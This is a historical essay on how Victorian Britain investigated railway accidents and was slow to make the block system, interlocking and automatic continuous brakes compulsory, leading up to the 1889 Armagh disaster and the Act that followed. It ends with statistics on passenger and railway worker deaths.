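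An inquest jury had to decide whether anyone was to blame for a death, and the obvious candidate was whoever had made the last mistake. An inspector could ask why the mistake had been so easy to make. Colonel Yolland, who had inspected the Ballynahinch line, objected to inquests after a collision at Brockley Whins, near Newcastle, where the jury criticised a railwayman for something that was part of his duty. The law paper on railway signalling quotes his view that inquests were "singularly ill calculated to ascertain the real causes of railway accidents". He added that they sometimes helped a company to hide its mismanagement from the public. His criticism was harsh, and he was defending his own department's methods, but the Clayton verdict fits it fairly well, because a manslaughter charge could not be brought against the company's rules, shifts and instruments.

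An inquest also required a death, so when a collision bruised a few passengers but killed no one, only the Board's officer was likely to ask what had caused it.

### Repeated findings

A finding was harder to dismiss as bad luck or a signalman's carelessness when several reports repeated it. Tyler had recommended keeping trains apart by distance several times before Clayton. In the Bangor collision of March 1856, the goods train had left Conway 17 minutes ahead of the mail and travelled at 20 miles an hour, while the mail travelled at 40. Tyler calculated that the mail would catch up after eleven and a third miles, and Bangor was more than 14 miles away. The company's rules allowed both departures, so the two trains were bound to meet at their usual speeds. He advised the company either to work the line by telegraph or to leave much longer gaps between slow trains and fast ones.

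In May a coal train on the same company's Mold branch ran down a steep incline into cattle trucks that had broken away from the train ahead, and Tyler again asked for a telegraph. In August an express hit a goods train standing outside Rhyl station. "I can only repeat the remarks that I then made", Tyler wrote, referring to Bangor.

The Rhyl report also shows a gap in the reporting requirements. The station master had earlier written to his superintendent asking for a signal further out, to stop trains from running into goods wagons at the station. He said there would probably have been a collision the night before if he, a porter and a cokeman had not been "very sharp". The company had still not supplied the signal when the express arrived. The Acts required companies to report accidents but not narrow escapes, so the Board learned of his warning only after the accident he had warned of.

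The Railway Department compiled the officers' findings each year. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways*, for 1856, covers 71 inquiries. Negligence by junior staff contributed to 27 accidents but was the sole cause of only six. Three were due solely to circumstances nobody could have guarded against. The officers traced nearly all the rest at least partly to faulty works or vehicles, missing equipment, too few staff or a bad system of working. Fifteen accidents involved a lack of proper signals and seven a lack of brakes. Ten happened at facing points, where a train can take either of two tracks, and in eight of these the company had relied on self-acting points to stay in position without anyone holding them. The report concluded that such points were unsafe on a main line, and that most of the collisions would not have happened if drivers had been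 able to stop within three or four hundred yards.

Some of these findings became requirements for new railways. Several accidents in earlier years had happened because an engine waiting in a siding stood partly across the main line. The officers therefore insisted that every new railway end its sidings in a separate dead end or fit them with locked blocks. They could only recommend this precaution on lines already open, and the London and North Western had a similar accident in January 1856.

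Members of Parliament also used the reports. In July 1869, according to Hansard, one member cited official findings that some companies had stopped enforcing a time interval between trains without replacing it with a distance interval. He listed several later collisions, including one at New Cross that injured 100 people, and asked what had become of the Board's circular to the companies about the block system. By then the reports had persuaded the department and some of Parliament, but eight years after Clayton the department was still relying on letters to the companies. Its officers investigated another 86 rear-end collisions in detail between 1870 and 1878, according to a history of railroad accidents reproduced by the Catskill Archive.

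### Wider powers in 1871

Railway inspectors investigated accidents for some 30 years before Parliament gave them formal powers to do so. They could enter and examine a railway, but they depended on the company's cooperation, or on an inquest, for witnesses and papers. The UK Parliament's 1871 Act let them compel both, and greatly extended what companies had to report without being asked.

| | Act of 1842 | Act of 1871 |
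|---|---|---|
| Injuries to report | Serious injury to the public using the line | Death or injury of "any person whomsoever" |
| Accidents without injury | Serious accidents, if the Board asked for returns | Any collision involving a passenger train, any passenger train leaving the rails, and other dangerous kinds that the Board named |
| Time allowed | 48 hours for notices, 14 days for returns | The earliest practicable post, or immediately by telegraph if the Board ordered it |
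| Penalty for not reporting | £5 a day | Up to £20 for each offence |

The new penalty applied to any failure to report, whereas the old penalty for a missing notice applied only if the omission was wilful. The new penalty was not obviously heavier. Anyone who knowingly signed a false return could go to prison.

Under section 4 an inspector could summon anyone who worked for a railway company, from a porter to the general manager, and demand any books or documents he considered important. Anyone who refused without a reasonable excuse faced a penalty of up to £10, and up to £10 a day for withholding a document. For serious accidents the Board could order a formal investigation in open court, with evidence on oath. A magistrate or judge might preside, with an inspector to advise on technical matters. A coroner could also ask the Board to lend him an expert, which partly addressed Yolland's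 complaint.

Every inquiry had to end in a report on the causes, and section 7 required the Board to publish it. Previously, the Board had sent reports to the company with a covering letter. In one such letter, sent to the London and North Western three weeks before the Clayton accident, the Board asked that Tyler's latest report "be laid before the Directors". Directors could more easily ignore a report that shareholders and newspapers had not seen.

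The inspector's visit was much more informative than the company's notice. In July 1876, according to Hansard, the President of the Board of Trade told the Commons that a company had sent him nothing about a fatal accident near Bristol beyond what was already in the newspapers. But he had telegraphed the inspector, Tyler, to go there at once.

Despite these powers, section 3 stated that no inspector should exercise "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". An inspector could question the traffic manager, read the train registers and tell the public that a line was dangerous, but the company could keep running it unchanged. The rule left responsibility for safety with the people who ran the trains, as the Board wanted. But it also meant that an inquiry could influence a company only by embarrassing it, and a company that was stubborn or short of money could tolerate a good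 deal of embarrassment.

### Injuries to railway workers

The system served passengers much better than railway workers. The Act of 1840 asked for returns of accidents "attended with personal injuries", which in theory included employees. Esbester (2006), in *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere*, notes that some companies sent no returns, and those that did appear to have counted only passengers. The 48-hour rule of 1842 then covered only the public.

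The Board's figures for 1856 suggest that companies left out many injuries to workers. They reported 27 passengers killed and 298 injured, or about 11 injuries for each death. For their own workers, including contractors' men, they reported 142 killed but only 80 injured. Part of the difference is real, because a collision can bruise many passengers at once, while a man struck by an engine usually dies. But this can hardly explain why companies reported 12 deaths and only seven injuries among men coupling and uncoupling vehicles, when the same report describes a large number of workers being crushed between buffers every year. By 1899 companies were reporting nearly 27 injuries for every worker killed, and Esbester considers even those figures unreliable.

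The companies' accounts of these deaths also went largely unchecked. From the companies' reports, the Board attributed 112 of the 142 deaths in 1856 to the victims' own misconduct or lack of caution. Yet its officers investigated 71 accidents that year and blamed junior staff alone in fewer than one in ten. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since most of the inquiries concerned trains and most of the workers died one at a time, on the track or while shunting. Even so, if officers had investigated more of the deaths, they would probably have found more causes like those at Clayton, such as long hours and poor equipment. The companies had little financial reason to look for such causes because, as Esbester explains, the courts had largely prevented injured employees from claiming compensation.

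The Act of 1871 formally closed the gap by requiring notice of injury to any person, but it only permitted the Board to inquire into a worker's death and did not require it to. Hansard records that in March 1889 an MP asked whether the Board had held any inquiry into the death of Stephen Gurr, a track worker killed at Norwood Junction while placing fog signals. By the MP's account, Gurr had worked 21½ of the 24 hours to seven that morning, and went back on duty after six hours' rest. His employer was the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway, whose 24-hour shifts Tyler had condemned in 1861. The government did not appoint inspectors specifically to investigate accidents to railway employees until the 1890s, when it appointed two.

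## Signals, brakes and the long wait for compulsion

Inspecting officers often ended an accident report by naming equipment that would have prevented the accident. In May 1873 Sir Henry Selwin-Ibbetson, an MP who wanted the government to have the power to require such equipment, went through three years of these reports and counted what had been missing. Hansard's *Railway Accidents Resolution* gives his totals.

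| Missing equipment | 1870 | 1871 | 1872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocking | 60 | 53 | 42 |
| Block system | 43 | 32 | 55 |
| Enough brake power | 10 | 6 | 13 |

The officers investigated 122 train accidents in 1870, 159 in 1871 and 221 in 1872. Some accidents may appear in more than one row of the table, but missing equipment clearly contributed to a large share of them. The Board of Trade had recommended the block system to every company in an 1854 circular and complained of weak brakes in another in 1858. Colonel Yolland had been asking for interlocking since the mid-1850s, more than 30 years before the Act of 1889.

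### Stopping distances and the block system

A train braking at a constant rate a from speed v travels a distance d = v²/(2a) before it stops. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the stopping distance, and doubling the braking rate halves it.

In government trials in 1875, trains with only hand brakes slowed by about 0.71 feet per second every second. A train travelling at 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second, would therefore need 44² ÷ (2 × 0.71) feet to stop, which is about 455 yards. The trials produced a standard for good continuous brakes equivalent to slowing by about 3.26 feet per second every second, which shortens the stopping distance to 99 yards.

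Under time-interval working, as Byles describes it, a signalman showed a danger signal for perhaps five minutes after a train had passed, then a caution signal for a further period, and then "all right". Two trains running five minutes apart at 30 miles an hour are two and a half miles apart. If the front train breaks down, the one behind reaches it five minutes later. Unless someone runs back along the line to stop him, the second driver has to see the stationary train in time. Captain Tyler had found curves north of Brighton where a driver could hardly see a quarter of a mile (440 yards) ahead. With hand brakes, a driver doing 30 miles an hour would just fail to stop in that distance. At 40 he would need about 810 yards, and would hit the stationary train at about 27 miles an hour. With strong brakes he would stop from 40 in 176 yards.

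A longer interval helped only if the front train got moving again in time. After a collision at Straffan, in Ireland, in 1853, someone published a book advising passengers to get out and wait beside the track whenever their train stopped between stations. The story comes from *Is Lawrence Lessig's concept of "code v law" anticipated by the development*, the law paper on railway signalling, which also explains how the block system came to work.

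The company divides the line into sections and puts a signalman at each boundary. Before letting a train into a section, the first signalman asks the second by bell code whether the line is clear. If it is, the second turns a telegraph instrument to "line clear", and the first can then clear his signal. The instrument shows "train on line" from the time the train enters the section until it passes the second signalman, who looks for the lamp on its last vehicle, because a missing lamp would mean that part of the train was still in the section. If a train breaks down in the section, the signal behind it therefore stays at danger until the train gets moving again and leaves the section.

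The block system prevents one train from running into the back of another, but in its early form it relied on signalmen to follow the procedure. Yolland told a House of Lords committee that men would still make mistakes under it, as they would under any system, but that it undoubtedly made such collisions less likely. Engineers later added electric locks so that a signalman could not clear his signal until the next signalman had accepted the train. Some companies weakened the system by letting a second train into an occupied section after a delay, and according to Byles the resulting accidents damaged the block system's reputation.

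### Interlocking

Points are the movable rails that steer a train onto one track or another, and a clear signal is dangerous if the points beyond it are set the wrong way. At first each signal had its own handle at the foot of its post, and the man in charge ran from one to the next. Byles repeats a story about a railway policeman at Watford who, in about 1846, saved himself the walk by working a signal from his hut with a wire and a weight. Companies then began to group the levers in one place. This was quicker, but a hurried man could clear the signal before moving the points, then forget to move them.

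Interlocking makes this mistake physically impossible. In the form that eventually prevailed, each lever slides a metal bar with notches cut in its edge, and a small loose piece of metal sits between neighbouring bars. When the signalman pulls the lever for a main-line signal, its bar pushes the loose piece into a notch in the bar of the points lever, locking that lever in place. To change the points, he must first put the signal back to danger. The same principle works for a frame with dozens of levers. Interlocking prevents collisions and derailments where tracks meet or cross, but it cannot stop a driver from passing a signal at danger or keep trains apart on plain track.

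*On the Fixed Signals of Railways* traces the idea of interlocking to Bricklayers' Arms Junction in London, where in 1843 a Mr Gregory brought the chains from all the signals into one frame. Byles dates the first proper locking frame to 1856, at the same junction. The inspectors began pressing companies to adopt interlocking in about 1860. After a collision at Walton Junction in 1862, the Board's officer suggested interlocking there, and five years later its absence caused another collision there. Yolland complained that a signalman with 30 years' service would now stand trial for manslaughter, when "the expenditure of a small sum" would have prevented his mistake.

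The new equipment also created a danger, because a man working points from a distant signal box could not easily see whether they had closed fully, and might move them under a passing train. An express accident at Wigan in 1873 drew attention to this, and opponents blamed interlocking. Engineers responded with a bolt that could enter only if the points were fully closed, and a bar beside the rail that a train's wheels held down, so that nobody could withdraw the bolt while the train was passing.

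### Continuous brakes and the Newark trials

With hand brakes, a driver who saw danger whistled for his guards, who screwed down the brakes on their own vehicles. A continuous brake runs through the whole train and lets the driver apply it himself. In the simple vacuum brake, he did this by sucking air out of a pipe that connected all the vehicles. If carriages broke away, the pipe came apart, air rushed in and the brakes released just when they were most needed. An automatic brake is fail-safe because it comes on if the pipe comes apart. The Westinghouse version, for example, keeps compressed air in the pipe while the train is running, with a reserve of air on each vehicle. Any loss of pressure in the pipe applies the brakes, so both halves stop if the train breaks in two.

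After a fatal accident at Shipton, near Oxford, in December 1874, Tyler reported that continuous brakes throughout the train could have stopped it without casualties. A Royal Commission on railway accidents then arranged brake trials at Newark in 1875. Catskill Archive's *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter from an American book of about 1879, describes how eight brakes competed, each on a specially prepared train of a locomotive and 13 vehicles. Two engineers supervised, with help from the Royal Engineers, and the trains made some 70 runs over six working days. Three of the brakes were American: the Westinghouse automatic, a Westinghouse vacuum brake and Smith's vacuum. The British entries included steam, hydraulic and air brakes.

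In the first runs, trains using only hand brakes took 1,120 yards to stop from an average of 47 miles an hour. The Westinghouse automatic brake won clearly, and the Commission used its results to set a standard of 275 yards from 50 miles an hour on level track, with the distance at other speeds nearly proportional to the square of the speed. The hand-braked trains had taken more than four and a half times the standard distance for their speed, which was about 243 yards. The six days of trials gave decisive results on stopping distance but could not show how often a brake would fail in daily service. Colonel Makins, an MP with railway interests, told the Commons in 1879 that even the Westinghouse sometimes failed.

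In 1877 the Commission recommended a law requiring every train to have enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances. The government did not bring one in. Instead, in August 1877, the Board sent the companies a circular with five conditions for a good continuous brake:

- It had to stop trains efficiently and act at once, and both drivers and guards had to be able to apply it easily.
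- It had to apply itself instantly in an accident.
- It had to work on the engine and every vehicle.
- The company had to use it regularly in daily working.
- It had to be made of durable materials that were easy to maintain.

These five conditions described what a brake should do without specifying a particular design, although at most two of the brakes then available met them all. The London and North Western had meanwhile adopted an emergency brake that its locomotive superintendent had helped to invent. The Board told the company that this was not a continuous brake "in any reasonable sense of the word" and warned of personal responsibility if people died because it lacked a better one. By June 1879 the company had fitted its emergency brake to 2,052 carriages. Its chairman told shareholders that the directors were firmly against self-acting brakes.

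Other companies preferred Smith's vacuum brake, which was cheap and easy to understand but not automatic. By then it was used almost twice as much as the Westinghouse. Trains that combined carriages from companies with different brakes often had to rely on hand brakes, so each new choice made agreement harder. The Board's case also suffered when Tyler, after leaving the inspectorate, announced in a lecture on brakes that he was considering an offer to join the Westinghouse company, which he later accepted. One engineer in the audience called the lecture "an elaborate puff". His critics had reason to be suspicious, but the Newark measurements did not depend on him.

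### The case against compulsion

Parliament came closest to early action in February 1873, when Lord Buckhurst asked the Lords to approve a bill requiring the block system and interlocking on new lines at once and on all lines from January 1878. According to Hansard, Buckhurst said that only about 4,500 of the country's 15,000 miles of railway used the block system, nearly 20 years after the Board's first circular. Earl Cowper replied that these miles included the busiest lines, and that most of the progress was recent.

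Lord Houghton argued that the public wanted fast and frequent trains and would accept a small risk to have them. He thought the block system would slow traffic and be useless on a line with two or three trains a day. He also feared that strict mechanical rules would reduce railwaymen to machines when they ought to use their judgement.

The fear about traffic was reasonable where a section ran from one station to the next. If the stations were five miles apart and trains ran at 30 miles an hour, only one train could leave every ten minutes. An extra signal box halfway would allow one every five minutes, as often as under the old interval. Byles records that once companies divided their sections in this way, the block system increased the number of trains a line could carry. The underlying objection was the cost of equipping and staffing the extra boxes.

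Selwin-Ibbetson tried to answer the objection about cost with the companies' own figures. The Midland Railway had put 422 of its 972 miles under the block system, and its manager, James Allport, estimated that the rest would cost £66,000 to equip and £55,550 a year to maintain. With 5 per cent interest on the £66,000, the annual cost came to £58,850. The company had paid £46,670 in compensation for accidents in 1871. Calculated the same way, the Great Northern would spend £19,924 a year and had paid £24,190 in compensation.

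These comparisons overstated the block system's savings by assuming that it would prevent every accident for which a company had paid, but they also left out damage to the companies' own trains, which must have been considerable. A board of directors could honestly conclude from such figures that safety would not pay for itself. The figures also included almost nothing for railwaymen, whose deaths cost the companies little. Selwin-Ibbetson proposed making companies compensate injured employees, and expected the cost to drive directors to adopt the equipment in their own interest.

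Makins put the cost of an automatic brake at about £60 for an engine and £27 to £30 for each other vehicle, excluding fitting, or up to £80,000 for his whole railway. He said the directors would pay if they could be sure they would not have to replace the brakes. He warned that the patent owners would double their prices if Parliament made such brakes compulsory. He asked the Board to say which brake it wanted. That would have spared the companies the choice but made the Board answerable for it.

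A select committee of the Lords advised against proceeding with Buckhurst's bill that session. Its members accepted that the block system and interlocking made railways safer, but feared that if the law required particular improvements, companies "might rest content with fulfilling the requirements of the law" and spend less on others. A dozen companies had also told the committee that they were already installing the equipment. Chichester Fortescue, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that Parliament should wait to see whether the companies kept their promises.

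Some companies had done the opposite of what the committee feared. Allport had told an earlier committee that he "entirely" disagreed with the inspectors about interlocking, and that the Midland fitted it because the Board would not otherwise let it open a new line. By 1873 Selwin-Ibbetson was praising the Midland for extending the block system over its main lines as fast as it could, so compulsion on new lines had evidently not made the company content with the minimum. In any case, the committee's argument could apply only to companies that would do more than the law required. Yolland, asked whether companies would adopt the block system if left alone, said, "I do not think they will."

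Ministers' other main argument was that government control would weaken engineers' and companies' own responsibility for safety. In 1880 Joseph Chamberlain, President of the Board of Trade, defended the Board after the Tay Bridge, which one of its officers had passed, fell with a train on it. He told the Commons that if a department had to correct and guarantee engineers' designs, it would replace the engineer's real responsibility with "the unreal and delusive responsibility of a public office". Two years later, according to Hansard, he rejected regular government inspection of bridges and carriages, saying it would need "an army of officials" and make companies less careful. Another MP, Mr Lea, had warned in 1873 that if the Board controlled how a company worked, nobody would know whom to blame after an accident. He wanted the state to buy the railways instead.

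Chamberlain's argument is strong where an official has to approve a design that he cannot check as thoroughly as its makers can. It is much weaker against a requirement to keep two trains from being in one section at the same time, because the company would still choose the instruments, train the signalmen and answer for their work. The Board had required such equipment on new lines for years without running those lines itself. Companies also bore less of the responsibility that Chamberlain wanted to protect than he suggested. They paid compensation after a collision, but usually a signalman or a driver, like the man at Walton Junction, faced a criminal court, rather than a director who had refused to buy the equipment.

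Ministers had better grounds for caution about fixed rules, because some early ones had turned out badly. Many of the first private railway Acts required level-crossing gates to be normally closed across the railway. This made little sense as trains became more frequent, and the Act of 1842 reversed it. An early four-ton limit on the weight of wagons did not last either. After Parliament required a means for passengers to alert the crew in 1868, the Board approved an alarm cord, but later withdrew its approval because the cord was unreliable. The Act still worked, because it required a means of communication approved by the Board and did not specify a cord. If Parliament had required continuous brakes in 1873, before anyone had compared them properly, it might well have chosen a type that was not automatic. That risk justified waiting for the Newark trials, but not waiting another 14 years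 after them.

Selwin-Ibbetson's own proposal would have let the Board order the equipment "where necessary", so that it could excuse a quiet branch line. Fortescue thought this worse than Buckhurst's bill, because it would give the Board more discretion than any department would want to use. The proposal never came to a vote. The sitting ended at a quarter past eight because fewer than 40 members were in the House.

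### Publicity as pressure

Fortescue offered returns instead of compulsion, and Parliament passed an Act for them in August 1873. The *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873*, published in the Irish Statute Book, required each company to report every February how many junctions, sidings and crossings on its passenger lines met the inspectors' usual requirements, and how many did not. Companies also had to report the mileage worked under each signalling system, separating the absolute block system from the looser kind that let a second train into an occupied section. A company that failed to report faced a penalty of up to £5 a day. The Board could now make companies state how far their old lines fell short of its requirements for new ones. Even this annoyed some members. Hansard records one telling the Commons in July 1873 that "the constant pressure on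 railway companies ought to cease".

The share of passenger-line connections that were interlocked rose from 40 per cent in 1873 to 90 per cent in 1889. The total number of connections also grew, from about 26,000 to 38,765, so companies interlocked more than 24,000 in 16 years. Not all of this was due to the returns, since some of the connections were new and had to pass inspection anyway, and directors also had to consider accidents and compensation. But publicity did influence some boards. Selwin-Ibbetson said directors had told him that an earlier debate, in 1871, had strengthened those of them who wanted the equipment and had been losing the argument over its cost.

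In 1878 Parliament extended the method to brakes. Companies had to report every half-year what continuous brakes they had, how many miles their passenger trains ran with and without them, and how often the brakes failed. The early returns showed that only a sixth of passenger locomotives and a fifth of carriages had any kind of continuous brake at the end of 1878. According to Hansard, Arthur Peel MP told the Commons in June 1879 that companies had equipped another 3 per cent of engines and 4 per cent of carriages in the latest half-year. At that rate they would have needed about ten more years to finish the carriages and 14 for the engines, and many of the brakes they were fitting did not meet the Board's conditions.

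A speaker in a later debate, recorded in Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*, called these returns "the method of publicity". This method worked best on large companies, whose failings newspapers and members of Parliament were likely to notice. A company with quieter lines could report the same poor figures every year, and the Board could only publish them.

### Armagh, 12 June 1889

One such company was the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. In June 1889 it ran an excursion from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint for about 800 people, most of them Sunday-school children. Major-General Charles Hutchinson's official report of 8 July, reproduced as the Board of Trade's *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, describes what happened.

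The train had to climb a steep single line for about three miles out of Armagh, mostly at 1 in 75. The company had chosen an engine for 13 vehicles, but so many passengers came that the train left with 15. The driver, Thomas McGrath, had never driven on that part of the line. He told the station-master that he had instructions to take only 13 and, by his own account, the station-master replied that other drivers who came there did not grumble. Mr Elliott, a senior clerk in charge of the excursion, had arranged for the engine of the next regular train to help push, but he cancelled this when McGrath said he could manage.

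The excursion train left at 10.15, a quarter of an hour late, and at 10.33 it stopped about 200 yards short of the summit. The regular train was due to leave Armagh at 10.35 and could have pushed it over, but Elliott decided not to wait. He planned to divide the excursion train, take the front five vehicles to a siding at the next station, and come back for the other ten.

The train had a continuous vacuum brake on every vehicle, but it was not automatic. When the assistant guard separated the pipes between the fifth and sixth vehicles, the brakes on the rear ten released. These vehicles, full of passengers, now depended on one hand brake in the last carriage and some stones behind the wheels. McGrath let his engine roll back slightly to start, and the front part of the train bumped the rear. The rear vehicles rolled over the stones and crushed them. Elliott put down more, then jumped onto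 the step of the last carriage and shouted to the guard to tighten the brake. The guard and two passengers were already trying to turn the handle further. The staff had locked many of the doors on both sides, so most passengers could not get out while the carriages were still moving slowly.

Hutchinson estimated that the runaway carriages reached about 40 miles an hour. Without friction, a carriage would reach about 56 in a mile and a half on a slope of 1 in 75. The regular train had left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. On this line a driver had to carry a staff or a ticket for the stretch ahead, which prevented trains from meeting head-on but allowed one to follow another into the same stretch. The regular train's driver saw the carriages when they were about 500 yards away and had slowed his train to about five miles an hour when they hit its engine, on an embankment 46 feet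 high. The collision destroyed the last three vehicles of the excursion. By the date of the report 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under, and the company had reported 260 injured.

The collision also broke the regular train in two. Its vacuum brake was not automatic either, so both parts ran back towards Armagh until the driver and the guard stopped them with hand brakes.

Hutchinson repeated the journey with the same engine and a similar train, loaded to match the weight of the passengers. An experienced driver took it over the summit at about 15 miles an hour without difficulty. Hutchinson then divided the train on the slope and had the front part bump the rear. The hand brake in the last carriage held all ten vehicles. He concluded that on 12 June the guard had not fully applied this brake, or that a passenger had moved the handle while the guard was outside placing stones. He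 held Elliott most responsible, for dividing the train without testing the brake and for calling the guard away from it. The company's rules also required a guard to go back 1,200 yards at once to stop any following train, but nobody had gone.

Staff had made several mistakes at Armagh, but Hutchinson did not rely on better staff to prevent another such accident. He thought an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, because the ten vehicles would have stayed where they were however hard the engine bumped them. He claimed less for the block system. It would have kept the regular train at Armagh station. The runaways would then have lost speed on the level track before hitting a stationary engine or going into a siding, though some people would probably still have died.

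*The Battle of the Brakes*, by an American, had predicted ten years earlier that only a great disaster would put an end to brakes that were not automatic. It argued that their usual reliability made them more dangerous by encouraging "fatal confidence". Elliott, who had been conducting excursions for about ten years, had similar confidence in the hand brake, and said he would not have divided the train if he had doubted it.

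On 15 July an MP asked the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, whether the company used the block system on only 23 of its 518 miles of line. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach confirmed this and added that the company had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. He said the Board also recommended a guard's brake vehicle at the tail of every train, but had "no power to enforce this precaution".

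### The Act of 1889

Hicks Beach had already promised a bill to make automatic brakes compulsory if Hutchinson found they would have prevented the disaster. The Act passed on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It covered brakes and the block system, and also interlocking, which had played no part at Armagh.

Section 1 of the UK Parliament's Act let the Board order a company, within a set time, to adopt the block system on any or all of its passenger lines, to interlock its points and signals, and to use continuous brakes on all trains carrying passengers. The Board could allow exceptions. It had to consider how much traffic a line carried, and to hear any company or person it thought entitled to be heard. This was very close to the discretionary power that Selwin-Ibbetson had proposed in 1873 and that Fortescue had thought no department would want.

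The five conditions for brakes came almost unchanged from the circular of 1877. The most important change concerned automatic action. The circular had called for a brake that acted by itself "in case of accident", while the Act required one that applied itself after "any failure in the continuity of its action". This clearly covered a train that someone had divided on purpose. The Board's orders did not define the block system or interlocking, and Byles assumed that companies could choose their own methods as long as these worked. Because the section described what the equipment had to do, it went out of date slowly, and it remained in force until 1997.

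Compulsion still took time. The Board issued its order to the Great Northern of Ireland on 20 November 1890, almost 15 months after the Act, and gave the company 18 months to complete all three improvements. Hansard shows that at the end of 1890 the company used the block system on 14 per cent of its double track and less than 9 per cent of its single track. It had added only 16 miles during the year. It had interlocked the levers in 125 of the 473 places where the inspectors' requirements applied.

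The Board also authorised the company to raise £60,220 of new capital for the work, or about £111 for each mile of its railway. In June 1891 an MP asked whether the Board would take the company to the Railway and Canal Commission if it missed the May 1892 deadline. Hicks Beach said he could not promise to do so without knowing the circumstances.

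## Whether railway safety laws reduced deaths

British trains had already become much safer for passengers when the Board of Trade began issuing orders under the Act of 1889. The risk of dying in a train accident more than halved between the late 1870s and 1900, and most of the improvement probably came while companies could still decline to re-equip their old lines. Parliament did much less to protect railway workers, and acted later. It is hard to tell how much the laws reduced deaths in either group, partly because they also changed which deaths companies had to report.

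### Passengers

*Railway Statistics* (Farnworth, 2024) summarises a 1903 article by J. Holt Schooling in The Railway Magazine. Passenger deaths fell from one per 17.9 million journeys in 1877–81 to one per 75.6 million in 1897–1901. With 2.9 billion journeys in the first period and 5.5 billion in the second, this implies about 162 deaths and 73 deaths. Injuries fell from 4,330 to 2,988, or from one in about 670,000 journeys to one in 1.8 million.

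The fall in deaths looks steeper than it was because the first period, 1877–81, includes the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879, which killed everyone on the train, probably 60 to 75 people. Without that disaster, the rate for the period would have been about one in 30 million.

Schooling counted only deaths from causes beyond the passengers' control, mainly collisions and derailments, which leaves out most of the passengers who died. *The Railway Death-Rate*, a report in the Wellingborough & Kettering News in August 1891, says that 118 passengers were killed in 1890, only 18 of them in accidents for which they were in no way responsible. The others included people who fell while getting on or off trains.

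The figures from before the 1870s do not make this distinction clearly. William Farr, a statistician at the General Register Office, estimated from the companies' returns of 105 passenger deaths in 1866–68 that the risk of death was about one in 8 million journeys. He thought the risk had fallen fivefold since the 1840s, but also that the returns were too low, because companies probably left out people who died of their injuries some weeks later. *A Board of Trade return*, a short note on the official figures, gives 166 passenger deaths for 1906.

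The table shows these rates alongside the adoption of the equipment. The rates for 1856, 1890 and 1906 are approximate because they use passenger totals from neighbouring years.

| Period | Journeys per passenger death, all causes | Journeys per passenger death, causes beyond the passenger's control | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840s | 1.6 million | – | Time intervals on most lines |
| 1856 | 4 million | – | Block system on a few stretches |
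| 1866–68 | 8 million | – | Block system on under a third of the network, even by 1873 |
| 1877–81 | – | 17.9 million | Continuous brakes on a fifth of carriages in 1878; interlocking at 40 per cent of connections in 1873 and rising |
| 1890 | 7 million | 45 million | Interlocking at 90 per cent of connections in 1889 |
| 1897–1901 | – | 75.6 million | All three devices compulsory wherever the Board had ordered them |
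| 1906 | 7 million | – | As above |

The first column of rates hardly changes after the 1860s, and part of the reason must be the wider duty to report from 1871. Block working, interlocking and brakes could also do little for a passenger who stepped off a moving train. The second column is therefore the better test of the safety laws, although it depends on companies and officials having fairly judged who was at fault for each death.

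Collisions alone show a similar improvement. Hansard (1913) records that collisions involving passenger trains killed 12 passengers and injured 970 in 1875, and killed 2 and injured 456 in 1912, when the railways carried more than twice as many people. Comparing two years gives only weak evidence about deaths, since one bad collision can multiply a year's total, but the injury figures are more reliable because they are larger.

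All these rates are per journey. Farr put the average journey in the 1860s at 9.6 miles. If suburban traffic later shortened it, the risk per journey would have fallen even if a mile of travel had become no safer. Rates per train-mile would partly avoid this problem, but they are harder to find. Schooling's figures for 1900 imply roughly one passenger killed in a train accident for every 15 million passenger train-miles, out of a total of 220 million.

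### Railway workers

Companies reported 142 deaths among their workers in 1856 and 788 in 1874, the latter according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer*, a page by the present rail regulator, ORR. The railways had grown, but probably not enough to explain a fivefold increase, and the Act of 1871 had widened the duty to report. The total was 582 in 1899, according to Esbester, and 438 in 1906. Accidents that did not involve trains killed another 45 on railway premises in 1906.

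Injuries are even harder to compare. In 1856 the companies reported fewer workers injured than killed. The National Archives' *Record revealed* describes one company's own accident register for 1860–65, which lists 629 casualties, more than half of them staff, and only 194 deaths. That is more than two injuries for each death, so companies evidently knew of many injuries they never reported to the Board.

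British death rates per worker are available from 1889, when reporting was better. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* compares them with American rates. In the British figures, "trainmen" means guards, brakemen and shunters.

| Deaths per 1,000 workers | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| British trainmen | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
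| American railway workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| American trainmen | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The death rate among British trainmen almost halved in 12 years, before the Board had made any rules about their equipment. Even so, about one in 450 trainmen died at work in 1901.

Parliament was slow to protect railway workers partly because they died one or two at a time. The 582 workers killed in 1899 were more than seven times the toll at Armagh, but no single accident could have shocked the country as Armagh did. Esbester adds that companies had many allies in Parliament, refused to recognise trade unions, and rarely had to pay when a worker was hurt. Parliament passed no law specifically about railway workers' safety until 1893, when it let the Board deal with excessive hours. The MPs who promoted that Act sympathised with the unions, but they presented it as protection for passengers.

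During the 1890s the unions grew, fewer company directors sat in Parliament, and an Act of 1897 made compensation for injured workers automatic. The Great Western Railway paid just under £8,600 in 1898 for injuries to passengers and workers together. In 1913 it paid just under £32,000 for workers alone, and about £5,100 for passengers. Directors now had the financial reason to protect workers that Selwin-Ibbetson had wanted to give them in 1873.

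The Railway Employment (Prevention of Accidents) Act of 1900 let the Board of Trade make general rules and give specific orders for workers' safety. Colonel Sir Francis Marindin, of the Board's Railway Department, had opposed wider powers because he thought they would take responsibility away from the companies, much as Chamberlain had argued about bridges. The companies got the bill heavily revised and then slowed the Act's use. The Act listed brakes on goods wagons among the matters needing attention, but the Board did not make rules on them until 1911. Those rules gave the owners of the largest fleets up to 20 years to comply. Companies kept winning extensions until the government suspended the rules in 1939.

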